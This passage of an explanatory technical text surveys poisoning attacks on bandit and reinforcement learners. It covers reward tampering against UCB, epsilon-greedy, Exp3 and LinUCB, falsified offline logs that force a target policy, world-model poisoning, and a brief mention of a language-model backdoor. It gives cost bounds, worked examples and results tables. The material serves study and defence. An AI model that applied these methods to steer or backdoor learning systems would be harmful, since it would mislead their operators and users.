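Some bandit algorithms, by contrast, never recover. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) discusses one that pulls all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average is clearly behind. An attacker who controls the first few rounds can get the best arm dropped, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the total. In a similar form of click fraud, bots make searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never click on it, so the advertising system rates the advertisement as unpopular.

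This weakness comes partly from the algorithm. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, compares the best known guarantees for the two problems. Apart from constant factors, they limit regret to

(log N) / Δ + √(C · (log N) / Δ) with expert advice, and

(N log T) / Δ + √(C · (N log T) / Δ) for a bandit algorithm,

where N is now the number of experts or arms and T is the number of rounds. These figures measure regret on the falsified results, and measuring it on the true ones adds at most 2C. The bandit algorithm pays more because it sees less, but its losses still grow no faster than in proportion to the attack. A bandit algorithm can therefore be built to recover from an attack of limited size. The guarantee requires, however, that the attacker choose each change before finding out which arm the learner will pull.

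### Paying only when the learner deviates

In the example, the online attacker's changes to the rewards totaled 0.75 because it didn't need to change the reward when the learner pulled B. This is possible only if the attacker sees the chosen arm before changing the reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes strong from weak corruption on this basis: under strong corruption the attacker sees the choice first, and under weak corruption it must commit beforehand.

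A weak attacker who wanted to take 0.15 off every pull of A would have to prepare that change in all 10,000 rounds. If every prepared change counts, as it does in C, the total is 1,500. The attacker could reduce this total by concentrating on the early rounds, when the learner explores most. Reducing A's rewards to 0 for the first 100 rounds requires a total change of 60 and, as shown above, usually works against this learner, but that is still 80 times the strong attacker's total. Liu and Shroff give this difference between the attackers as the reason they found bandit algorithms defenceless while Lykouris and colleagues could design a robust one.

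A weak attacker, who must commit to a corruption before seeing which arm the learner chooses, does better against a predictable learner. UCB chooses its arm by a fixed calculation, so an attacker who knows the past rewards can work out the next arm and loses nothing by committing first. If the algorithm chooses at random, the attacker can't work out the next arm in advance.

The total change an attacker must make to the rewards also depends on how much the learner explores. If the learner in the example explored in 10% of rounds throughout, it would pull A about 500 times, and the attacker would have to change the rewards by a total of 75. Like the learner's regret, this total grows in proportion to the number of rounds if exploration stays constant, but only logarithmically if exploration fades at a rate of 1/t. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can achieve logarithmic growth without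 knowing the arms' true averages.

The learner's efficiency helps the attacker, because a no-regret algorithm is guaranteed to seldom pull an arm that looks inferior, which limits how often the attacker has to intervene. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) makes a similar connection for a problem in which a learner guesses an unknown value and finds out only whether the guess was too high or too low. If the learner does not know how large the attack may be, an attack only twice the size of its normal regret can make its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

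### Changes that spread to earlier states

For a reinforcement learner, a reward also affects the value of the states that lead to it. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The last move before the goal is worth 10, the move before that is worth 9, and a move ten steps from the goal is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. If an attacker keeps reducing the goal's reward to 0, all of these values eventually fall to 0. In basic Q-learning, the change spreads backwards one step at a time.

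One false reward can therefore affect decisions many steps earlier, but discounting weakens its effect on them. Suppose the learner can also take a prize of 3 immediately, and the attacker wants it to do so. Raising the prize by about 0.9 would make the two options equal, while the goal's reward would have to be lowered by about 2.3 to do the same. Changing the goal's reward is the better choice mainly if many routes lead to the goal and the attacker wants to steer the learner away from all of them.

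The same mechanism can mislead the attacker. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one of two actions earns less immediately but eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward. An attacker who tried to harm the learner by minimising only its next reward would steer it towards that action, which is better for the learner in the long run.

Values spread backwards whether the learner collects its own data or learns offline, but if it collects its own, an attacker can also keep it away from whole regions of the environment. Suppose that after the poisoning, the better route requires five moves in a row that the learner considers inferior, and the learner picks one of two actions at random 10% of the time. It makes each such move with probability 0.05, and all five with a probability of about one in 3.2 million. A bandit algorithm with the same exploration would try its neglected arm once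 every 20 rounds on average.

### When the poison fades

Continued learning can also weaken the effect of poison. In the Q-learning example where each update moves an entry halfway to its target, each update also halves the influence of an old reward on that entry. After ten updates, less than a thousandth of that influence remains. A learner that averages all its rewards keeps the false one, but true rewards dilute it.

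Some reinforcement learners discard old data. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in small steps that make successful actions more likely, are normally on-policy learners of this kind. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) note in *Execute Order 66* that poisoned data from an outdated policy can no longer influence training. The attacker has to keep making new poison to suit the current policy. In their attack, this required access to the learner's internal parameters throughout.

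The effects of poison can also fade in supervised learners, which is probably why Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers often struck near the end of the data stream. Further clean training also weakened the language-model backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. But an online supervised learner keeps receiving clean data whatever its model predicts, so correction continues automatically. In Q-learning, a false entry fades only when the learner tries that action in that state again, and a successful attack makes this rare. Discarding old data has the same limitation, because the new data come from a policy that the poison has already shaped.

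### Supervised systems that choose their own data

Many systems that use supervised learning also influence their later training data. A bank, for example, may train a classifier on past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The bank finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it rejects would have. If false records lead the classifier to reject a group of reliable borrowers, the bank stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. A spam filter has a milder form of the problem, since users can check their spam folder for legitimate messages but often don't.

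Such a system learns by supervised methods, but when the bank retrains it on the results of its own decisions, it is closer to a contextual bandit algorithm with two arms, "accept" and "reject", where only "accept" reveals anything about repayment. It does not share every weakness of a reinforcement learner, because rejecting one applicant normally has little effect on who applies next. To keep collecting repayment data, the bank could explore by accepting a small random share of the applicants that the classifier would reject, though this costs money whenever one of them fails to repay.

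## How is a learner poisoned through a fixed record of past decisions?

An offline learner falls between a supervised learner and one that explores. Its log records sequential decisions, and one decision may have led to the next, but the log is complete before training starts. An attacker can therefore test an attack on a copy before the victim trains on the log, as in supervised poisoning.

The attacker needs a way to change the log. Ma points out that an insider at a recommender system could alter the files that store past recommendations and ratings. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an outsider could do so. Developers save money by training on experience that others share openly, and anyone who shares data can falsify part of it.

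### Forcing an article on one kind of reader

The 2018 attack by Ma and colleagues on a contextual bandit algorithm is set on a news website like the one in the earlier example. The attacker edits the day's clicks before the nightly update so that the next day the site will show a chosen article (the target arm) to readers with a chosen profile (the target context), such as certain political views.

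The algorithm describes a reader by a list of numbers, x, and fits a separate linear rule to the records of each article. It then gives article a the score

score(a) = x · θ_a + bonus_a(x),

and shows the article with the highest score. The first term is the predicted reward, with θ_a as the fitted weights. The second is an exploration bonus like the one in UCB, and it is large when the log has few records of that article for similar readers.

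The attacker adds a change u to each recorded reward, choosing the changes that

minimise Σ u², subject to score(a*) ≥ score(a) + ε for every other article a.

Here a* is the target article and ε is a small safety margin. This is a two-level problem like Mei and Zhu's, because the scores depend on the learner's own fitting. But the fitted weights are a weighted sum of the rewards, and the bonus does not depend on the rewards, so each constraint is linear in the changes. This makes the problem a convex quadratic programme that standard software can solve.

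In one simulation with five arms, the attacker wanted the algorithm to choose arm 2, which had the lowest score. The attack changed the arms' scores from 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 to 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604. The attacker raised arm 2's score, lowered those of arms 3 and 5 to just below it, and left arms 1 and 4 alone because their scores were already low enough. To lower an arm's score, the attacker mainly reduced its rewards in contexts similar to the target context.

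Ma and colleagues also tried the attack on 8,000 real visits to Yahoo's front page, covering 20 articles. A visitor either clicks or doesn't, so each reward had to be 0 or 1. They solved the problem with rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, then rounded each one. They attacked three reader profiles, each time promoting the article that the algorithm rated lowest for that profile, and all three attacks succeeded.

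| Target profile | Visits with this profile in the test data | Rewards changed | Test visits that got a different article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 54% |
| In between | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 50% |

The attacker changed between 0.1% and 1% of the log, but the changes were large relative to the number of real clicks. Every change was a fake click on the target article, and the reported ratios of changes to rewards imply that the log contained only about 250 real clicks, an average of 12 or 13 per article. For the most common profile, the attacker added 82 fake clicks to a single article.

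The last column of the table shows the side effects. The attacker wanted to influence one reader profile, but the learner fits one rule per article for all readers, so fake clicks also change what other readers see. A site would probably notice if half its visitors suddenly got different articles. In simulations, the median side effect fell from 44% to 3.5% of contexts as each context contained more numbers, so detailed reader profiles may make such an attack easier to hide.

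The attack is not always possible, even if the attacker can set rewards to any value. Ma and colleagues proved that it fails exactly when some rival article meets two conditions:

- The recorded contexts for both the rival and the target article have nothing in common with the target context (mathematically, they are all at right angles to it).
- The target article's bonus is smaller than the rival's bonus plus ε.

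Suppose the profile records only whether a reader lives in the north or the south, and the site has never shown either article to a southern reader. Both predicted rewards for southern readers are then zero regardless of the clicks in the log, so the site chooses between the articles using only the bonuses. With plentiful records, this obstacle disappears, and the attacker can target any context except one that is all zeros. Good coverage still forces the attacker to falsify more, as in the earlier examples, but an attack needs at least some relevant records to falsify.

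### Forcing a policy on a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner's log also records the state that followed each action. The learner that Ma and colleagues attacked in 2019 estimates an MDP from the log. For each state and action, it uses the average recorded reward as R and the observed frequencies of the next states as P. It then solves the Bellman equation for this MDP and adopts the best policy. The attacker knows the log and the algorithm, can change only the rewards, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy π.

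The attacker looks for the smallest changes to the rewards that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π(s′)) for every state s and action a, and

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π(s).

The second condition makes the target action the best in every state by a margin of at least ε, so the attacker can replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with the Q-value of the target action. The maximum was the only nonlinear part, so the problem is again convex.

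The two-state example has a discount factor of 0.9 and a log of four records, one for each action in each state. The attacker wants the learner to move in both states, with a margin of 1, and measures the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The smallest attack that achieves this goal swaps the rewards.

| State and action | Original reward | Poisoned reward | Original Q-value | Poisoned Q-value |
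|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B, move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Swapping the two actions in the earlier calculation gives the new Q-values. Moving forever is now worth 10, while staying once and then moving forever is worth 9. The change to the rewards has size √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. No smaller change works, because the reward for staying was 1 higher than the reward for moving and now has to be 1 lower, a total change of 2 in each state. Splitting this change equally between the two rewards gives the smallest sum of squares.

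Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can impose any target policy in this way, provided that the log contains every action in every state and the attacker can set rewards to any value. The proof works backwards from the Q-values. Give the target action in every state a Q-value of ε and every other action 0, then rearrange the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce these values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

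The best action in every next state is worth ε, so the attacker sets the reward to (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for every other action. In the two-state example, these rewards are 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. They impose the target policy with a reward change of size 2.69, compared with 2 for the best attack, but the method works whatever the transition probabilities are.

### What carries over from supervised poisoning

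As in supervised learning, the attacker makes all the changes before training and solves a two-level problem that becomes convex if the learner is simple enough. The attack on the contextual bandit algorithm is especially similar to poisoning a straight-line fit, such as the one for Lake Mendota. A false reward for one reader also affects predictions for others because the algorithm uses the same weights for all of them.

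In an MDP, as in the earlier example of the goal, a false reward also affects decisions in the states that lead to it. This happens even when the learner keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, so that no two states share weights. Suppose the attacker in the two-state example wants the learner to move from A to B and then stay there. The attacker can raise the reward for moving out of A, but must raise it by more than 1. Raising the reward for staying in B works once the increase is more than 0.11. If that reward is 1.12, for example, staying in B forever is worth 11.2, and moving there from A is worth 0.9 × 11.2 = 10.08, more than the 10 for staying in A. Falsifying a record from B therefore changes the learner's decision in A. The increase can be small because the reward is counted again for every step the learner would stay in B.

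### How the cost depends on the log

The cost of the best attack depends on how bad the target policy looks to begin with. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's Q-value falls short of the best alternative's, plus ε. If the target policy already has the required margin everywhere, G is 0. Ma and colleagues proved that

½(1 − γ) · G · n^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · G · T^(1/p),

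where T is the number of records and n is the number for the rarest combination of state and action. The exponent p sets how the attacker measures cost: p = 1 adds up the absolute changes, p = 2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and p = ∞ counts only the largest change.

In the two-state example, G is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds for p = 2 are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true cost is 2. The gap between the bounds is wide and grows as γ approaches 1, so they are more useful for showing how the cost grows with the size of the log than for estimating it. If the log contained each of the four records 100 times, the cost would rise from 4 to 400 for p = 1, rise from 2 to 20 for p = 2, and stay at 1 for p = ∞.

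Uneven coverage again helps the attacker. If the log contained 100 records of staying but only one of moving for each state, an attacker who measures the total absolute change could raise the two rewards for moving by 2 each. The total would be 4, the same as for the original four records.

### Grid worlds and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on three larger problems, and it succeeded on all of them. In the first, the learner must cross a grid to reach a goal worth 2. It loses 1 for entering a white cell and 10 for entering a grey one, so the best route is a long one that avoids the grey cells. The attacker wanted it to take a shortcut through them. In the second, also a grid, the learner prefers a nearby goal worth 1, and the attacker wanted it to go on to a distant goal worth 2. In the third, the controller of a simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded steps to drive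 to a particular point and stop, and the attacker wanted it to stop somewhere else.

| Problem | Attack cost (p = 2) | Size of the original rewards (p = 2) | Rewards changed when p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a shortcut | 2.64 | 21.61 | 1 |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 10 of 400 |

It can be misleading that the attacker's changes look small relative to the original rewards. Adding 100 to every reward in a log would not alter the best policy or the size of the changes the attacker needs, but it would make those changes look tiny by comparison. In the two-state example, the change has size 2, which is larger than the original rewards' size of 1.41.

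In the first grid, the attacker who added up absolute changes needed to falsify only one reward, raising it by 3.27. That reward was for an action taken after the learner had reached the goal, where every reward was originally 0. In the falsified record, staying at the goal earned 3.27 at every step, so arriving early became worth two losses of 10 on the way. This is an extreme case of a reward that changes decisions in other states. The same attack would not work on a learner that treats reaching the goal as the end of the task, because there would be no later rewards to falsify.

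An attacker can impose any policy on the grids but only some policies on the vehicle. The vehicle's controller models its motion with linear equations and its losses as quadratic, so the target policy has to be the best policy for some quadratic loss. Ma and colleagues met this condition by choosing the new stopping point first and calculating the policy from it.

These exact methods do not extend to learners that use deep neural networks. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) adapts a method from supervised learning that estimates how much each example influences the fitted parameters. The attack makes the largest changes to the records with the largest Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for that record. On a simulated walking robot, the strongest version reduced the score of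 CQL, a standard offline algorithm, from 3,718 to 681, while random noise reduced it to 3,152. The derivation treats the value of the next state as fixed and so ignores how changes spread from one state to another, which makes it weaker support for the method than the experiments are.

### Poisoning a learned world model

An attacker can also falsify the recorded states that actions led to. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) mainly studies a victim with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state after each action. Before every step, the victim uses the model to simulate several hundred short sequences of actions, then takes the first action of the best sequence. False predictions can therefore make a bad sequence look good.

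Hu and colleagues consider a developer who trains a world model on a large data set and later updates it regularly with records from machines in use. Their experiments cover a single update. The attack is offline because the attacker edits a finished set of 5,000 records before the model trains on them. The results do not show what would happen over several updates, when the poisoned machine's own behaviour would supply the next records.

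The attacker may change the next state in at most 10% of the records, and leaves the states, actions and rewards alone. In the main experiments the attacker also knows the model's parameters and can collect clean data from the environment. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker searches for a harmful world model, one that leads to bad plans although its predictions stay close to reality.
2. The attacker picks the 500 records that disagree most with this harmful model and adjusts their next states so that ordinary training moves the victim's model towards it. A penalty keeps the changes about as large as the clean model's normal prediction errors.

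Across 12 simulated tasks, the attack reduced the average score by between 4% (a running cheetah) and 25% (a running dog). On two tasks, a version that aimed at a randomly distorted model did more damage than the full attack, so the first-stage search did not always help. This version cut the score by 17% instead of 8% when pushing an object, and by 19% instead of 17% when stacking cubes. These figures come from settings that favoured concealment. In a walking task with a weaker penalty, the score fell from 866 to 844 when the attacker changed 1% of the records, to 521 at 10%, and to 242 at 30%.

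The number of false records seems to matter, not just their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. The walking score was 679 with 500 false records among 25,000 (2%), but 739 with 250 among 5,000 (5%). The scores varied a lot between attempts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

An attacker who falsifies next states faces a problem that supervised poisoning does not have. In a log of consecutive steps, the next state in one record is also the starting state in the following record, so a defender can spot a mismatch between them. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version of the attack that changes both entries together. With 5% of the records poisoned, it reduced the walking score from 868 to 784.

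### Logs that give an online learner its start

Companies often start a bandit algorithm on old records and then let it learn online. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add fake records to the initial log but can't interfere afterwards. Each fake reward must be valid, such as a rating from 1 to 5 stars, and the attack is measured by the number of fake records. The attacker wants a UCB algorithm to choose the target arm in every online round.

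The attacker can fake high rewards for the target action or low rewards for the other actions. Fake high rewards lose their effect over time because the algorithm keeps choosing the target and collecting genuine rewards for it. Fake low rewards for another action keep their effect because the algorithm never tries that action again, so it collects no genuine rewards to correct them. But fake low rewards alone aren't enough if the target's genuine rewards are close to the lowest possible, because another action's average cannot go below that minimum and that action also gets an exploration bonus.

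In this case, the attacker has to keep the target's average some amount ρ above the minimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, K arms and T rounds, the number of fake records is approximately

T · ρ + (K − 1) · 9σ² · ln T / ρ².

The first part of the total is fake records favorable to the target, and the second is fake records unfavorable to the rivals, which shrink the rivals' bonuses. The total is smallest when the first part is twice the second, so two thirds of the fake records should be favorable ones about the target. Zeng and colleagues proved that every attack whose total is close to the minimum has this split.

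With ten arms, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 82,000 records of praise and 41,000 of criticism. This total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but here it is still 12% of that number. By the same formula, promoting a target whose true average reward is about 0.5 takes only about 1,100 records, nearly all of them criticism of the rivals.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings, and the algorithm recommended the target, the unpopular film *Glitter*, in every online round. But the log held only five genuine ratings per film, so in the example with ten arms and a million rounds, more than 99.9% of the records would be fake. The algorithm also gave every record equal weight, which a learner designed to handle corrupted data would not do.

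## How can an attacker steer a bandit algorithm by changing few rewards?

When a bandit algorithm learns online, an attacker can respond to each of its choices. Jun and colleagues study an attacker who stands between the world and the learner. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The world produces a true reward.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and subtracts an amount α, which may be zero.
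4. The learner receives the changed reward and updates its estimates.

The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in nearly every round while the average size of the attacker's change to the reward per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

### Knowing the gaps and guessing them

Jun and colleagues describe an oracle attack, in which the attacker knows every arm's true average reward. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts slightly more than that arm's gap, which is the amount by which its average exceeds the target's. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target looks best. Over T rounds, an algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls each inferior arm a number of times proportional to log T, so the total amount subtracted is proportional to the gaps times log T.

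Real attackers rarely know the gaps. A crude alternative is to subtract the same amount from the rewards of every arm except the target, but this works only if the amount is larger than the largest gap. In one simulation, the two arms had true averages of 1 and 0, and the attacker wanted the learner to pull the second. Subtracting 1.2 lowered the first arm's average to −0.2, and the attack worked. Subtracting 0.8 lowered it only to 0.2, so the learner kept pulling the first arm, and the attacker changed rewards by 0.8 in almost every round for no gain. Subtracting a very large amount avoids this failure but changes rewards more than necessary on every arm with a small gap.

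### An attack that estimates the gaps

The attacker sees the true rewards and can estimate the averages from them. Jun and colleagues use the following margin of error for the average of n rewards:

β(n) = √[(2σ² / n) · ln(π²Kn² / 3δ)],

where σ measures the noise, K is the number of arms and δ is a small probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average true reward so far stays within this margin of its long-run average in every round.

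Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker keeps the recorded average of every other arm at least 2β below the target's. The change in each round is the smallest one that does this:

α = max(0, S + r − n · (m − 2β(n*))).

Here S is the sum of the arm's earlier rewards as the learner recorded them, r is the new true reward, and n is the number of times the learner has now pulled the arm. m is the target's average reward, and n* is its number of pulls.

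In the earlier example, arm A has a true average of 0.6 and the target, arm B, has a true average of 0.5. Let σ be 0.1 and δ be 0.05, and suppose B has averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls. Then 2β is 0.106, so the attacker must keep A's recorded average at or below 0.5 − 0.106 = 0.394. Suppose A's first four recorded rewards add up to 1.40 after earlier changes, and a fifth pull gives a true reward of 0.62. The total would be 2.02, but the limit for five rewards is 5 × 0.394 = 1.97, so the attacker subtracts 0.05 from the fifth reward.

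The margin keeps A's average below B's until the learner next pulls A, even if B's average falls in the meantime. B's average stays within β of B's true mean, so it can fall by at most 2β. When the learner does pull A, the attacker can adjust the reward again. Epsilon-greedy therefore pulls A only when it explores.

### Why the cost grows only with log T

The total cost is the number of times the learner pulls A multiplied by the average change per pull.

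In the earlier example, a learner that explored with probability 1/t in round t pulled A about five times in 10,000 rounds. The expected number of pulls grows as half of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, so running 100 times as many rounds adds only about 2.3 pulls.

The average change per pull also stays small. The changes add up to the difference between the total of A's true rewards and the highest total the attacker allows. Per pull, that is the difference between the two arms' averages plus the margin, or about 0.1 + 0.106 in the example. As data on B accumulate, the margin shrinks. For K arms and an exploration probability proportional to 1/t, Jun and colleagues proved that the total cost grows no faster than

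(sum of the gaps) · log T + σK · √(log T),

apart from factors that grow even more slowly. The second term pays for errors in the estimates.

UCB needs a slightly different attack because its exploration bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing with time. The attacker therefore pushes the other arms' averages down by a further margin, Δ₀. UCB returns to an arm that it has pulled n times only when that arm's bonus, 3σ · √(ln t / n), exceeds Δ₀. Rearranging this condition, and allowing for the first pulls, limits the number of pulls of each other arm to

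2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) · ln T.

With σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 147 pulls, and a margin of 1.2 allows about three. The larger margin requires bigger individual changes to the rewards, but the total change is smaller. If the gap is 0.1 and we ignore noise, the limit on the total change falls from about 29 to about 4.

The best margin depends on T, and Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T could do as well. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that one can. Its attack uses a margin of 3σ · 1.1ⁿ, which grows each time the learner pulls the arm. The learner then pulls the arm at most 15 times in ten million rounds and at most 29 times in 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. The total change to the rewards grows with √(log T).

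Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do substantially better, and that an attack on epsilon-greedy must change the rewards by a total at least proportional to the gap times log T. The difference arises because epsilon-greedy explores at random whatever the rewards are, so the attacker has to change the reward on every exploratory pull. UCB explores according to its records, and a large early change can stop it from returning to an arm. Zuo concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit.

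### What the simulations found

Jun and colleagues tested their attacks on problems with two arms and normally distributed noise. The attacker's target was always the worse arm.

| Learner | Rounds | Target pulls without attack | Target pulls with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 10,000 | 6 | 9,994 |
| UCB | 10,000,000 | 156 | 9,999,998 |

The total change to the rewards grew in proportion to log t, as the proofs predict. Against UCB, most of that total came from a large change near the beginning, after which the target looked best for a long time. The experiments used toy problems in which a reward can take any value, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how the attack would work on clicks or star ratings.

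None of these attacks changes the target's own rewards, because an attacker who raised them would have to do so in almost every round. In the earlier example, raising B took about 2,000 times as much tampering as lowering A.

### Attacks that do not know the algorithm

The formulas above are specific to epsilon-greedy and UCB. Liu and Shroff propose an attack called ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation) for an attacker who does not know which algorithm the learner uses. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts a cautious estimate of that arm's gap:

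α = max(0, arm's average − target's average + β(n) + β(n*)).

Both averages are of true rewards. If A has averaged 0.6 over five pulls and B 0.5 over 100, the attacker subtracts 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.33, more than three times the gap. The excess shrinks as the learner pulls A more often. Liu and Shroff assume that the learner's regret is logarithmic with high probability, and they derive a cost proportional to

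(sum over the other arms of gap + 4β(1)) · log T.

In their simulations, ACE changed the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy, and by much more than Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB. This fits Zuo's explanation, because an attacker who does not know that the victim uses UCB cannot exploit the way UCB explores.

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in the claim that ACE works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret. A standard regret guarantee assumes that each arm's average reward stays constant. Under ACE, the changes to the rewards shrink as the estimates improve, so the average reward that the learner sees drifts upwards. The guarantee then no longer applies, so a proof can't rely on it.

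Garcelon and colleagues avoid the drift by replacing every reward from a non-target arm with random noise around 0, the lowest possible average in their setting. The learner then faces an unchanging problem in which the target is the best arm. Every no-regret algorithm must therefore choose the target in nearly all rounds, so the attacker's average change to the reward per round goes to zero. This certainty requires larger individual changes, because the attacker removes the whole reward each time rather than just the gap.

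Their proof covers contextual bandits in which each arm has its own weights, and its expected reward is the weighted sum of the numbers that describe the user. For LinUCB, which scores arms by predicted reward plus a bonus, like the news algorithm in the earlier example, the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows no faster than (log T)². If all arms share one set of weights, attacks that change rewards only slightly in total are sometimes impossible.

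In simulations of a million rounds with synthetic data, four algorithms chose the target more than 97.8% of the time on average under this attack, and more than 99.4% under a version of ACE. The drift is therefore a bigger problem for Liu and Shroff's proof than for their attack.

### Changing the context instead of the reward

Garcelon and colleagues show that an attacker can steer a bandit algorithm by changing the context, which is the learner's data about a user, without changing what the user does. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker scales up the context by a constant factor. The user's real response then looks small for such a large context, so the learner underestimates the arm.

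Suppose a user's context is the single number 1, and the user gives a reward of 0.8 for arm A and 0.5 for the target arm. The attacker changes the reported context to 4. The learner records a reward of 0.8 for a context of 4 and estimates A's weight as 0.8/4 = 0.2. For the next user with a context of 1, it predicts a reward of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for the target. Multiplying a context by 4 multiplies every arm's LinUCB score by 4, so the learner still pulls A in the attacked round, and the false context affects only A's estimate.

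The cost, which here is the total size of the changes to contexts, grows no faster than (log T)³. This bound requires more of the attacker than the attack on rewards does:

- The attacker has to know in advance which arm the learner will choose, which rules out algorithms that choose at random.
- The attacker needs a positive lower limit on the target's expected reward.
- The contexts must be small enough that the enlarged ones still look valid.

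The experiments went beyond these conditions. In each experiment, 30% of the arms were targets, and the table shows the share of a million rounds in which the learner chose a target. LinTS is a version of Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess of each arm's value from its current estimates and picks the arm with the highest guess. Jester and MovieLens are public data sets of ratings.

| Learner | Made-up data: without attack, with attack | Jester: without, with | MovieLens: without, with |
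|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 29%, 99% | 27%, 98% | 31%, 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 26%, 90% | 26%, 99.9% | 32%, 99.9% |
| LinTS | 27%, 31% | 26%, 97% | 33%, 99% |

The attack mostly worked on the two algorithms that choose at random, although the proof does not cover them. It failed on one of them, LinTS, when the data was synthetic.

A still weaker attacker controls only a single user's context, for example through malware that alters the browsing history on one computer. The attacker can make LinUCB choose a target arm for this user only if LinUCB would already choose that arm in some context. With 100 possible users, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on synthetic data and almost always on the other two data sets. The attacker has to alter the context at every visit, so the total alteration grows in proportion to the number of visits, and in this respect the attack resembles a test-time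 attack more than poisoning.

### Why a guarantee against hostile rewards does not help

Algorithms for adversarial bandits keep their regret low even if an adversary sets the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that an attacker can use this guarantee to steer the learner. The paper uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and assumes that regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^a for some a between ½ and 1. For Exp3, the classic algorithm for this problem, a is ½.

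The attacker reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm and leaves the target's losses alone. As in the earlier example of the two treatments, the learner's guarantee covers only what it observes, so it limits regret measured by these false losses. Suppose the target's loss is always at least ρ below 1. By the false losses, every choice of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret. If the guarantee limits regret to M · T^a, where M is a constant, the learner can choose other arms at most

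M · T^a / ρ

times. Each change is at most 1, so the same expression limits the attacker's cost. An algorithm with a better guarantee is cheaper to attack.

Low regret on the true losses would not always rule out such an attack either. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 0.999 and the target always has a loss of 1. Choosing the target in all of a million rounds gives a regret of 1,000, which is the square root of a million and so the kind of regret Exp3's guarantee allows. If two products are equally popular, a seller can make a system always recommend one of them without causing any regret.

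The attack is harder if the target's loss is sometimes 1, because the attacker cannot raise the other arms' losses above 1. Ma and Zhou's attack therefore also lowers the target's loss slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. Against Exp3, it caps the target's loss at 0.968 at round one million. The total change to the losses then grows as T^((1+a)/2), or T^¾ for Exp3.

They also proved that an attack that works on every algorithm with regret of order T^a must, against some of them, use an amount of tampering at least proportional to T^a. The easier attack matches this lower bound, but the harder one exceeds it.

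| Target's loss, other arm's loss | Share of rounds on target without attack | With attack | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8% | 92.4% | 114,000 |

These results are for Exp3 over a million rounds. The attack also often succeeded against a variant built to tolerate corrupted losses, but it required larger total changes to the losses. Even the easier attack requires far more total change than the attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB, where the total grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. This is because Exp3 keeps trying other arms much more often, and the attacker has to change the loss each time.

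### When rewards have a lowest possible value

Jun and colleagues allow the attacker to lower a reward without limit, and they note that bounded rewards would need a new analysis. In the example with σ = 0.1, if the target has a single reward of 0.5 so far, 2β is 0.62, and the attacker has to bring A's average down to −0.12. A click counts as 0 or 1, so no valid record can make the average negative.

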